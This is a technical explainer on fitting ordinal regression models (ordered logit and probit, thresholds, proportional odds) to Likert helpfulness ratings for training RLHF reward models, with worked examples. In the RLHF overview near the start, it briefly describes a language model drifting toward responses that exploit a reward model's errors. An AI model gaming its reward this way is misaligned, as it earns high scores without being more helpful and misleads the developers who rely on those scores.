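# Ordinal regression for Likert ratings in reward modelling

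## What does a Likert rating record, and how can a reward model learn from it?

A Likert rating is a grade that a person gives to a single thing on a short ordered scale, such as 0 to 4. Language model developers collect these ratings from annotators, who read a prompt and a response and grade the response for helpfulness or another attribute, such as correctness or verbosity. The developers can then use the grades to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is.

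Ordinal regression is the branch of statistics that deals with ordered grades. It uses the order of the grades and estimates the spacing between them from the data, without assuming that neighbouring grades are equally far apart. Most builders of reward models instead treat the grades as plain numbers or ask annotators to compare two responses.

### Reward models

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for problems whose goal is hard to specify. For example, people can usually recognise a helpful answer even though nobody has a formula for one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard three-stage procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a text-predicting model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They then collect human judgements of the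 model's outputs and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the language model can drift towards responses that earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors, without being any better. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal a proxy at best. He also explains that RLHF drew most of the attention after the release of ChatGPT but is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF remains the tool for qualities that no program can check, and Likert ratings record human judgements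 of those qualities.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), which its final layer uses to predict the next word. Developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward, and then train the whole network on the annotators' judgements. *IRPM* (2026) distinguishes these scalar reward models from generative ones, which output their judgement as text. The losses described below are for scalar models.

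### Ratings, comparisons and graded comparisons

Suppose a user asks, "How do I convert 68 °F to Celsius?" Response A is "20 °C." Response B is "Subtract 32, then multiply by 5/9. That gives 20 °C." Both give the right temperature, but only B explains the method the user asked about.

When rating, an annotator scores each response separately, and might give A a 2 and B a 4 for helpfulness. In a binary comparison, the annotator reads both responses and records only which is better. In a graded comparison, the annotator also records how much better it is, for example "B is slightly better" or "B is much better".

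In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each response in a pair from 0 to 4 on several attributes, then compare the two by choosing one of six graded verdicts. The researchers coded these verdicts from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), leaving out 0. Annotators could declare both responses invalid, but they could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. A 0 could appear only when the researchers averaged several annotators' verdicts and rounded the result.

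Ratings can be converted into comparisons, since a response graded 4 is presumably better than one graded 2, but they don't capture every preference. Two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable, and a five-point scale cannot record that difference. Among pairs with equal helpfulness grades, Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of cases. Their early attempts to train on comparisons computed from ratings also gave comparatively poor results. They suspect that annotators approach the two tasks with different expectations, so the difference between two separate grades does not quite match the judgement the same person would make on seeing the pair. Recovering ratings from comparisons is harder still, because "B is better" fits a pair graded 4 and 2 just as well as a pair graded 1 and 0.

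The American social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced his method for measuring attitudes in 1932. A respondent marks a level of approval or agreement for each of a series of statements on one topic, and the researcher adds up the marks. Strictly speaking, the Likert scale is the whole set of statements with its total, and each statement with its answer options is a Likert item. The difference matters when someone wants to treat the result as a number. Eight items graded 0 to 4 give a total between 0 and 32, and quirks in single items can partly cancel out. A single item has only five possible values, and there are no other items to offset its quirks.

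A helpfulness grade is a single item, and it is only Likert-like, since the annotator is not agreeing with a statement. Averaging three annotators' grades does not produce a Likert scale in the strict sense. The average reduces the noise from individual annotators, but all three answered the same question with the same five options, so if the step from 3 to 4 is unusually large for everyone, it is still unusually large in the average. Adding up the grades for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity does not produce a strict Likert scale either, because these are different qualities and a higher grade for verbosity is not obviously better.

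### Ordinal and interval scales

The usual starting point for deciding what one can do with a single grade is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, comes from ranking, and one can replace its numbers with any others that keep the same order. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so one can only change the unit and move the zero. Temperature is Stevens's example, and the conversion in the invented prompt above is a change of this kind.

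Helpfulness grades are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the rating procedure doesn't ensure that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2. An annotator might give a 3 to every sound answer and a 4 only to the rare excellent one, while using 1 and 2 for bad answers that hardly differ in quality.

This causes problems when someone averages the grades. Suppose one model's responses to three prompts receive grades of 2, 2 and 4, and another model's receive 3, 3 and 3. The means are 2.67 and 3, so the second model looks better. But an ordinal scale permits relabelling the top grade from 4 to 7. The first model's mean then rises to 3.67, higher than the second's, although no annotator has changed a judgement. The medians, 2 and 3, keep their order under any such relabelling.

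Stevens concluded that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales. But he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, and he added that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. The objection to averaging grades is therefore partly empirical. If annotators use a 0-to-4 scale with nearly equal steps, treating the grades as numbers introduces little error.

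The spacing between rewards matters in reinforcement learning because the last stage of RLHF maximises the *expected* reward, which is a mean over prompts and responses. The spacing therefore affects whether training favours a language model that is always decent or one that is sometimes excellent and sometimes mediocre. A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt can ignore the spacing, since any order-preserving change to the rewards leaves the same response with the highest reward.

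### Notation and training losses

Training a reward model means adjusting its network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model's outputs fit the annotators' judgements. Choosing a loss means assuming something about how annotators produce those judgements. The losses use the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | a prompt |
| y, y′ | two responses to the same prompt; in a comparison, y is the one the annotator preferred |
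| z | the grade that an annotator gave to one response, for example 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| r(x, y) | the reward, meaning the number that the reward model outputs for prompt x and response y |
| s | the latent score, an unobserved real number for the quality of a response; in an ordinal reward model, s = r(x, y) |
| ζ_k | the threshold on the latent scale between grade k and grade k + 1 |
| σ(t) | the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any real number into a probability |

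The simplest loss for ratings is the squared error, (r(x, y) − z)². If a reward model outputs 3.4 for a response with grade 4, the loss is 0.36. Regression reward models use this loss, including those that Wang and colleagues trained on the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Using it assumes that the grades are evenly spaced and that annotators' errors average out. If several annotators grade the same response, the output that minimises the total squared error is the mean of their grades, so Stevens's warning about means on ordinal scales applies to this loss. But the outputs are easy to read because they are on the same scale as the ratings.

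An ordinal likelihood does not assume that the grades are evenly spaced. It assumes that the annotator forms a noisy impression of the response's quality and reports the grade whose interval contains that impression. Five grades, numbered 0 to 4, need four thresholds, ζ_0 to ζ_3. For example, if the thresholds are −2, −1, 0.5 and 3, an impression of 0.2 gives a grade of 2 and an impression of 2.9 gives a grade of 3. Grade 1 then covers an interval of length 1 and grade 3 an interval of length 2.5, while grades 0 and 4 are each unbounded on one side. Training estimates the thresholds along with the network. The loss is −log P(z | s), where P(z | s) is the probability that the model gives to the observed grade z. A cumulative-link model derives this probability by setting the chance of a grade at or below k to F(ζ_k − s), where F is a cumulative distribution function.

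Ordinal regression uses the numerals only to order the grades, so relabelling the top grade from 4 to 7 changes nothing. Under squared error, the same relabelling would change every target of 4 to 7.

The third loss needs comparisons instead of grades. It comes from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone had language models to compare. Agresti (1992) introduces the setting with wine-tasters who try brands of chardonnay two at a time and say which they prefer. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, his own later review of the field, names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main areas of use. For reward models, the assumption is that the annotator prefers y to y′ with a probability that depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

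P(y preferred to y′ | x) = e^(r(x, y)) / (e^(r(x, y)) + e^(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The first expression gives each response a positive strength, e raised to its reward, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r(x, y)) gives the second expression. A reward gap of 0 gives y an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks y.

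The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the choice the annotator actually made:

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred response's reward is lower by 2. Minimising the sum of these losses over all comparisons is maximum-likelihood estimation. Liu and colleagues point out that if the network below the final layer stays fixed, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

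In this basic form, the loss does not use the strength of a graded comparison, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) both propose ways to use that strength. The latter estimates thresholds for it, much as an ordinal model does for ratings.

The Bradley-Terry loss also does not determine the overall level of the rewards. In the temperature question, B received a 4 and A a 2. If a reward model outputs 3.4 for B and 2.1 for A, the gap is 1.3 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.24. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the gap and the loss unchanged, but raises the summed squared error on the two grades from 0.37 to about 190. Liu and colleagues state the general result that comparisons identify only differences in reward. A Bradley-Terry reward of 3.4 therefore has no meaning on its own, while a regression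 reward model that outputs 3.4 predicts a grade between 3 and 4.

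## How do ordered logit and probit models turn a score into rating probabilities?

Ordered logit and ordered probit, the two main cumulative-link models, use a set of thresholds to convert an ordinal reward model's score into a probability for each grade from 0 to 4. This conversion is needed because the score's scale has no fixed link to those numbers.

### Deriving the probabilities

*Modeling Ordered Choices* (Greene and Hensher, 2009) illustrates the hidden scale and its intervals with the ratings from 1 to 5 that Netflix at the time asked subscribers to give films after returning the DVDs. A viewer who simply enjoyed a film and one who was wildly enthusiastic could both give it a 5.

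An annotator's impression of a response is the latent score s plus some noise ε. The noise covers anything that moves the impression away from s, such as a lapse of attention or a personal dislike of bullet points. The basic model assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every response. It also assumes that all annotators share the same thresholds, which Greene and Hensher admit is unrealistic in many applications.

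Jackman (2000), in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, a set of lecture notes for political scientists, derives the probabilities in a few steps. The annotator gives a grade of k or lower when the impression is at or below ζ_k. The probability of this is

P(z ≤ k) = P(s + ε ≤ ζ_k) = P(ε ≤ ζ_k − s) = F(ζ_k − s)

where F(t) is the probability that the noise is at most t. To get the probability of grade k alone, one subtracts the probability of a grade of k − 1 or lower:

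P(z = k) = F(ζ_k − s) − F(ζ_(k−1) − s)

The lowest grade has no threshold beneath it, so its probability is F(ζ_0 − s). On a scale from 0 to 4, the highest grade has the remaining probability, 1 − F(ζ_3 − s). The thresholds have to increase from ζ_0 to ζ_3, or some middle grades would have negative probabilities.

In Jackman's notes, the score s is a weighted sum of predictors. In a reward model, the network's last layer usually computes s as a weighted sum too, but of features that the earlier layers extract from the text. The formulas that turn s into grade probabilities are the same in both cases.

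### A worked example

For example, an ordered logit, in which F is the logistic function σ, might have thresholds at −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 2. For a response with a score of 1, subtracting the score from each threshold gives −3.5, −2, −0.5 and 1. Applying σ gives 0.03, 0.12, 0.38 and 0.73, which are the probabilities of a grade of at most 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first value is the probability of grade 0, the differences between neighbouring values are the probabilities of grades 1 to 3, and the remainder is the probability of grade 4. The column for s = 1 below shows these five probabilities.

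| Grade | s = −1 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Mean grade | 1.55 | 2.74 | 3.63 |

A higher score s always raises the probability of getting *at least* a given grade, but it can lower the probability of a particular good grade. Grade 3 becomes more likely as s goes from −1 to 1, then less likely by s = 3 because 4s replace 3s. The mean grade also rises with the score, by about 1.2 between s = −1 and s = 1 but by only 0.9 between s = 1 and s = 3, since no annotator can give more than a 4.

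If an annotator gives this response (s = 1) a 3, the loss is −log 0.354, or 1.04. A grade of 0 would produce a loss of 3.53. For ordered logit, the slope of the loss with respect to the score has a simple form:

slope = P(z > k) − P(z < k)

where k is the grade the annotator gave. For the grade of 3, the slope is 0.27 − 0.38 = −0.11. The negative sign means that the loss falls as the score rises, so training pushes the score up a little. The push stops at s = 1.25, halfway between the two thresholds around grade 3, where higher and lower grades are equally likely.

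Because 4 is the highest grade, its loss keeps falling as the score rises, from 1.31 at s = 1 to 0.31 at s = 3. Training on a response with this grade always pushes the score up, but less strongly as the score rises. Under squared error, by contrast, a reward model that outputs 5 for a response with grade 4 incurs a loss, and training pushes the output back down towards 4.

### Where the models came from

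From the 1930s, toxicologists used probit analysis to relate the dose of an insecticide to the share of insects it killed. The method handled only two outcomes, dead or alive. Aitchison and Silvey generalised it in 1957 to study an insect that passes through a fixed series of life stages. An observer can see which stage an insect has reached but not how long each stage takes. Time corresponds to the score, and the life stage to the rating. They also suggested using the method for experiments in which a poison leaves insects unaffected, slightly affected, moribund or dead.

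In 1975, McKelvey and Zavoina turned the model into a form of regression for social scientists and illustrated it with congressional voting on the 1965 Medicare Bill. They assumed that the variable of interest has an interval scale, but that data collection groups neighbouring values together. In 1980, McCullagh presented the ordered logit as the "proportional odds model" and recommended it because it is easy to interpret. Greene and Hensher remark that biologists and social scientists have developed these methods largely independently of each other.

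McCullagh motivated his model with a hidden continuous scale, but he noted that the formulas do not require one. This matters for helpfulness ratings because it is far from obvious that annotators perceive a single quantity called helpfulness. Anderson, who extended the models in 1984, observed that a doctor assessing a patient on an ordered scale uses several pieces of information in practice. An annotator may likewise weigh correctness, completeness and tone. Ordered logit can still predict the grades well, but s then summarises those considerations rather than measuring one thing.

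A clear order among the grades also does not guarantee that s measures quality. For example, an ordinal model fitted to verbosity grades estimates latent verbosity, and a more verbose response is not always better.

### Logistic and normal noise

Ordered probit uses noise with a standard normal distribution, whose standard deviation is 1. Ordered logit uses the standard logistic distribution, which is also symmetric and bell-shaped but has a standard deviation of π/√3, about 1.81. Scores and thresholds are therefore larger in ordered logit, so comparing the raw numbers from the two models would be misleading.

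After rescaling, the logit and probit models are hard to tell apart. The cumulative probabilities of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.7 stay within about 0.01 of the standard logistic's everywhere. Using this normal noise in the worked example changes the five probabilities at s = 1 from 0.03, 0.09, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.27 to 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.28. Greene and Hensher find that applications divide fairly evenly between the two models and that nobody has made a compelling case for either. Historically, people chose the logistic for its convenient mathematics.

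The choice between logit and probit can matter when a grade is far from what the score predicts. Suppose a response has a score of 3 and an annotator gives it a 0, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. That grade has probability 0.004 and loss 5.5 under logistic noise, and probability 0.0006 and loss 7.4 under the rescaled normal noise. The slope of the ordered-logit loss never exceeds 1 in size, whereas the slope of the ordered-probit loss keeps growing as the grade becomes more surprising. Careless grades therefore affect an ordered probit more, which is a modest reason to prefer ordered logit for noisy annotation.

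The complementary log-log noise distribution is asymmetric, so the results depend on whether the analyst puts the grades in increasing or decreasing order, as the online guide *Ordered regression models* points out.

### Two grades and logistic regression

If annotators can give only a thumbs-down (0) or a thumbs-up (1), one threshold remains, and ordered logit becomes

P(z = 1) = 1 − σ(ζ_0 − s) = σ(s − ζ_0)

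This is ordinary logistic regression with an intercept of −ζ_0. With five grades, the same formula, P(z > k) = σ(s − ζ_k), holds at each threshold. An ordered logit for grades 0 to 4 therefore amounts to four logistic regressions, one for each way of splitting the scale into lower and upper grades. They share the same score and differ only in their intercepts.

The formula also matches the Bradley-Terry probability, with the threshold in place of the other response's reward, so grading a response is mathematically like comparing it with a series of fixed standards.

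### The proportional-odds assumption

Sharing one score across all the thresholds is a strong assumption. In ordered logit, the log-odds of a grade at or below k are

log [P(z ≤ k) / P(z > k)] = ζ_k − s

If two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, the odds that the first gets a grade above k are e^(s₁ − s₂) times the odds for the second. The factor does not depend on k, which is why McCullagh called the odds proportional.

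In the worked example, going from s = −1 to s = 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, at every threshold. The odds of a grade above 0 rise from 4.5 to 33, and the odds of a 4 rise from 0.05 to 0.37. The probabilities change by different amounts, with the chance of a grade above 0 rising from 82% to 97% and the chance of a 4 rising from 5% to 27%. Ordered probit similarly assumes that a change in score shifts the normal quantile of P(z ≤ k) equally at every threshold.

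Williams (2008), in *Ordinal regression models*, warns that the assumption often fails in real data. It fails when a feature separates 0 from 1 but not 3 from 4. Suppose some responses to questions about mixing medicines include a safety warning and others don't. Annotators rate 20% of the responses without a warning as 0, compared with 5% of those with one. But a warning doesn't make an answer excellent, so 20% of each group get a 4.

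The warning therefore multiplies the odds of a grade above 0 by 4.75, a shift of 1.56 in log-odds, and leaves the odds of a 4 unchanged. If the warning is the only predictor, a proportional-odds model has to use the same log-odds shift for both. A shift of 0.78, halfway between, would predict 0s for 10% of the responses with a warning and 4s for 35% of them. The model would underestimate how much the warning reduces 0s and wrongly predict that it increases 4s. A language model trained on such scores could learn to add warnings to answers that are already good.

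A neural network can avoid part of this problem. If it can predict from the text which responses are at risk of a 0, it can raise the score for a warning in those responses only. But it cannot represent differences in how grades spread out among responses it scores equally, because a single score with fixed thresholds allows only one spread at each level.

### Relaxing the assumption

One remedy is to let selected features have a different effect at each threshold. For a feature with value v, the log-odds become

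log [P(z ≤ k) / P(z > k)] = ζ_k − s − d_k·v

where d_k is the feature's extra effect at threshold k. This is a partial proportional-odds model. In the medicine example, setting v to 1 for responses with a warning, d_0 to 1.56 and d_3 to 0 reproduces the observed shares of 0s and 4s. The generalised ordered logit goes further and allows every feature to have its own effect at every threshold.

The cumulative curves can cross. Greene and Hensher recount that Gurland, Lee and Dahm noticed this problem in 1960 when they modelled houseflies exposed to insecticide. A fly cannot be more likely to be dead than to be dead or moribund, but if the two curves respond to the dose at different rates, they cross at some dose and violate this constraint.

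The same thing can happen with grades. Suppose v is the length of a response in hundreds of words, the log-odds of a grade of 0 are −2.5 − 0.5v, and the log-odds of a grade of at most 1 are −1 − v. The two are equal at 300 words. At 400 words the model gives a 1.1% chance of a 0 and a 0.7% chance of a 0 or a 1, so the probability of a 1 is about −0.4%. The loss is undefined because it uses the logarithm of this negative probability.

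A developer can check a yes-or-no feature at both of its values, but length isn't limited to two values, and lines with different slopes always meet somewhere. This is a particular concern for reward models, because reinforcement learning can lead a language model to produce responses unlike any that annotators rated.

Williams also recommends models in which the spread of the noise varies. If τ is the spread for a given response, then P(z ≤ k) = F((ζ_k − s) / τ). Doubling τ from 1 to 2 in the worked example, with s still at 1, raises the chance of a 0 from 3% to 15% and the chance of a 4 from 27% to 38%. A larger τ could describe a response that annotators disagree about. Dividing by a positive number keeps the thresholds in order, so the curves cannot cross. But τ spreads the grades in both directions, so it cannot on its own reproduce the effect of a feature that affects only the bottom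 of the scale.

### Adjacent-category and sequential models

Cumulative-link models split the whole scale in two at each threshold. An adjacent-category model looks only at neighbouring grades:

log [P(z = k + 1) / P(z = k)] = s − δ_k

Here δ_k is the score at which grades k and k + 1 are equally likely. Psychometricians, who measure abilities and attitudes, know this family through two extensions of the Rasch model for test answers. Andrich's rating-scale model (1978) uses the same spacing between the δs for every question, while Masters's partial-credit model (1982) lets it vary by question.

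In a sequential model, also called a continuation-ratio model, a response starts at the lowest grade and at each grade either stops or moves up to the next. The probability of stopping at grade k, given that the response has reached it, is F(θ_k − s). Greene and Hensher report an argument for this model from Tutz, who reanalysed McCullagh's data on the tonsils of 1,398 children. Tonsils must become enlarged before they can become greatly enlarged, so the order of the categories reflects an actual sequence of events.

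The parameters of the three models are not interchangeable. The table sets them to −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 2 in each model, with a score of 1, and uses logistic noise for the cumulative and sequential models.

| Grade | Cumulative | Adjacent-category | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

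The cumulative model has the practical advantage of still applying when the rating scale changes. If a developer merges grades 3 and 4, the threshold ζ_3 disappears, but the other thresholds and the coefficients keep their meaning. Greene and Hensher quote Agresti's point that this lets researchers compare estimates from studies with different response scales. An adjacent-category model does not generally keep its form after such a merger.

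In return, an adjacent-category model can give features different effects at different grades without ever producing a negative probability. Its estimated δs can also be out of order. If δ_1 is higher than δ_2, grade 2 is not the most likely grade at any score. Andrich regards such disorder as evidence that the grades do not represent increasing levels of the attribute, so a developer could treat it as a possible sign of a badly written rating guideline.

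The models also treat repeated grades differently. Suppose two annotators both give one response a 3, and give another a 2 and a 4. In the adjacent-category model, if all annotators share the same δs, the total of the grades contains all their information about the score, so both responses get the same estimate. In the ordered logit with the thresholds above, the best-fitting score is 1.25 for the two 3s and about 1.44 for the 2 and the 4. Keeping only the average of several grades therefore discards a little information about s under the ordered logit, but none under the adjacent-category model. Even in the adjacent-category model, the expected grade is not a linear function of s.

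The cumulative model is a natural default for a helpfulness grade that an annotator gives in one judgement. A sequential model would suit a guideline that has annotators make a series of checks, such as whether the response is on topic and then whether it is free of serious errors, and assigns the grade at the first failure. Agresti (1999) notes that the cumulative and adjacent-category logit models both imply a stochastic ordering of the grades, so a higher score raises a response's chance of exceeding any given grade. The sequential model also has this property. Choosing among the three models therefore affects the spacing of the scores and the predicted shares of each grade more directly than it affects which response should rank higher.

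## How are the thresholds estimated, and what fixes their scale?

Training an ordinal reward model means choosing the network's weights and the thresholds together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. Ratings cannot determine all of these numbers because the latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so the developer has to choose both.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

The grade probabilities in a cumulative-link model depend only on the differences ζ_k − s. Adding 10 to every score and every threshold leaves these differences unchanged, so the original and shifted values fit any set of ratings equally well, however large. The location of the latent scale is therefore not identified.

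The ratings do not identify the unit of the scale either. If the noise has spread τ, the probability of a grade at or below k is F((ζ_k − s) / τ), so doubling the scores, the thresholds and τ leaves every probability unchanged.

Analysts remove both ambiguities by fixing some of the numbers in advance. The table applies three common conventions for doing this to the response that scored 1 in the worked example. All three give the same five grade probabilities.

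| What the analyst fixes | ζ_0 to ζ_3 | s | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constant term in the score; τ = 1 | −2.5, −1, 0.5, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ζ_0 = 0; τ = 1 | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| ζ_0 = 0.5; ζ_3 = 3.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2.83 | 0.67 |

The third convention makes the scores easier to read by putting them on roughly the same scale as the grades. A score of 2.83 falls between 2.5 and 3.5, the interval for grade 3. The two middle thresholds are evenly spaced only because the original ones were.

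The first convention works well for linear models but less well for neural networks. Even if a network's last layer has no constant term, the earlier layers can produce a nearly constant feature that serves the same purpose. The thresholds from two training runs can then all differ by the same amount, so it is better to compare the gaps between thresholds than their values. Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025), in *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, avoid this problem by using the second convention. Their network, which predicts the difficulty of exam questions, has ζ_0 set to 0 and a constant term in the last layer.

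In reinforcement learning, the choice of zero is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward does not favour any response. The choice of unit matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned version. A developer who changes the unit therefore has to adjust the penalty too.

### Fitting scores and thresholds together

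The standard method is joint maximum likelihood, in which gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and the thresholds at the same time.

Training on a rating widens the interval of its grade. In the worked example, the response has a score of 1 and a grade of 3, whose interval runs from 0.5 to 2. The slope of the loss is +0.67 with respect to the lower threshold and −0.56 with respect to the upper one, so training moves the lower threshold down and the upper one up. These two slopes and the score's slope of −0.11 add up to zero because shifting the score and both thresholds by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. A threshold settles where the upward effect of ratings in the grade below it equals the downward effect of ratings in the grade above it.

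Nothing in ordinary gradient descent stops one threshold from overtaking another, which would make a probability negative. The usual remedy is to train the logarithms of the gaps:

ζ_k = ζ_(k−1) + exp(α_k)

The gap between neighbouring thresholds is exp(α_k), which is positive for any real α_k, so the thresholds stay in order. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to α_k = 0.41, and if training lowers α_k to −3, the gap shrinks to 0.05. Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez (2019), in *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification*, use α_k² as the gap instead, which can be exactly zero. The grade between the two thresholds then has probability zero, and the loss is infinite if an annotator gives that grade.

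*Beyond Binary Preferences* also considers projected gradient descent, which moves the thresholds freely and then replaces them with the nearest set that is in order and has a minimum gap. This keeps the thresholds in their natural units, but the developer has to choose the minimum gap, and every step requires solving a small optimisation problem. The paper reports that the exponential version is more robust, although very negative values of α_k can cause numerical problems.

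Thresholds usually need a much higher learning rate than the network. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the best rates were 0.001 for the threshold parameters and 0.000001 for the network, while Thuy and colleagues set the threshold rate at 100 times the network's. Common optimisers such as Adam take steps of roughly the size of the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.000001 a threshold parameter would need about a million steps to move by 1.

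### Starting values and rare grades

The observed grade frequencies provide simple starting thresholds. If every score starts at 0, the ordered logit reproduces these frequencies when each threshold equals the log-odds of the cumulative share of ratings. For an ordered probit, each threshold equals the normal quantile of the same share.

| Grade | Ratings | Cumulative share | Starting ζ_k, logit | Starting ζ_k, probit |
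|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.04 | −3.18 | −1.75 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.12 | −1.99 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.32 | −0.75 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 280 | 1.00 | none | none |

For example, the first logit threshold is log(0.04 / 0.96) = −3.18. The three gaps are 1.19, 1.24 and 1.70, so the parameters α_1 to α_3 start at 0.17, 0.21 and 0.53.

These are only starting values, since the thresholds have to spread out as the scores do. If half the responses end up with a score of −2 and half with 2, the lowest threshold must be about −4.5 and the highest about 1.8 to reproduce the same frequencies.

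Thuy and colleagues instead start with thresholds that make all grades equally likely. For five grades, the thresholds are 0, 0.98, 1.79 and 2.77, with a constant term of 1.39. With the ratings in the table, the average loss would then start at 1.61, compared with 1.38 for thresholds based on the frequencies. Training can close this difference, but the model would start by giving each response a 20% probability of a 0, when only 4% of responses have that grade.

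Rare grades are a bigger problem. Of the retina photographs that Vargas and colleagues use, 73% show no diabetic eye disease, and the two most severe of the five grades account for only 2.5% and 2.0%. Annotators may likewise give few 0s to language model responses if the models are already good.

The estimate of the lowest threshold depends heavily on the number of 0s. With 40 zeros among 1,000 ratings and all scores equal, its standard error is 0.16. With 4 zeros it is 0.50, so a 95% confidence interval is about two units wide. If there are no 0s, the best value for ζ_0 is minus infinity. If a middle grade never occurs, the estimated thresholds on either side of it coincide.

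Training in small batches can also make the threshold for a rare grade unstable. Suppose 0.4% of ratings are 0s and each batch has 64 ratings. About 77% of batches then contain no 0s. In those batches the 1s push ζ_0 down and nothing pushes it up, so it drifts down until a 0 arrives and then moves up sharply. A developer can reduce these swings with larger batches or a lower learning rate, or merge the rare grade with its neighbour.

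### What a neural network loses

If the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features, the ordered logit loss (the negative log-likelihood) is convex in the weights and thresholds together. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse one.

Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, prove this for the logistic case. For a middle grade k, write a = ζ_k − s and b = ζ_(k−1) − s. The loss is then

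log(1 + e^a) + log(1 + e^b) − log(e^a − e^b)

The first two terms are convex. The third equals −a − log(1 − e^(−(a − b))), a linear term plus a convex function of the gap between the thresholds. If the score is linear, a and b are linear in the weights and thresholds, so the whole loss is convex in those parameters. Writing the gaps as exponentials loses convexity in the new parameters but adds no extra local minima, because each ordered set of thresholds corresponds to exactly one set of αs.

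In a neural network, the loss is still convex in the scores and thresholds, but not in the network's weights, because the scores are a nonlinear function of the weights. The result can therefore depend on the starting values and the order of the data. A developer can recover part of the guarantee by freezing the earlier layers and refitting only the final layer and the thresholds, which is a convex problem.

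Refitting only the thresholds is riskier. Freezing the scores also fixes their scale, which may not suit noise with τ = 1, so the developer should also fit τ. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, thresholds trained jointly with the network predicted graded comparisons much better than thresholds fitted afterwards to other reward models. The researchers kept τ at 1 for the later fits, which may explain part of the difference.

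### Thresholds that grow without limit

Setting τ = 1 fixes the unit, but how large the scores and thresholds are in that unit still depends on the noise in the ratings. If responses with high scores sometimes receive low grades, very large scores would make those grades almost impossible under the model, and the loss would be high. If the network fits every grade perfectly, the loss no longer limits the size of the scores and thresholds in this way.

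Theorem 3.1 of *Beyond Binary Preferences* shows that no finite set of weights and thresholds minimises the loss if the model can place every response's score inside the interval of its observed grade. Multiplying all these scores and thresholds by any c > 1 lowers the loss, because it moves the thresholds further from each score and so raises the probability of the observed grade. As c grows, the total loss approaches zero without reaching it. The theorem covers graded comparisons, where s is the difference between two rewards, but the same argument applies to ratings.

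The table shows the loss for a response that starts with a score of 1.25, halfway between thresholds of 0.5 and 2. This score fits a grade of 3 but not a grade of 4.

| c | Loss if the grade is 3 | Loss if the grade is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 7.50 |

The loss for a misfitting rating grows roughly in proportion to c, so a few such ratings can outweigh the gains from many good fits. The problem remains under the third convention, which fixes two thresholds, but there the noise spread τ shrinks towards zero instead.

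Disagreement between annotators can stop the intervals between thresholds from widening, but only if their grades are more than one apart. Suppose two annotators give the same response a 3 and a 4. A flexible network can place its score on ζ_3, the threshold between those grades, and keep widening the intervals on both sides, so that each grade's probability rises toward one half. If the annotators instead give it a 2 and a 4, widening the interval for grade 3 moves the score away from at least one of their grades, and the loss rises. Averaging the annotators' grades and rounding the result before training removes this limit.

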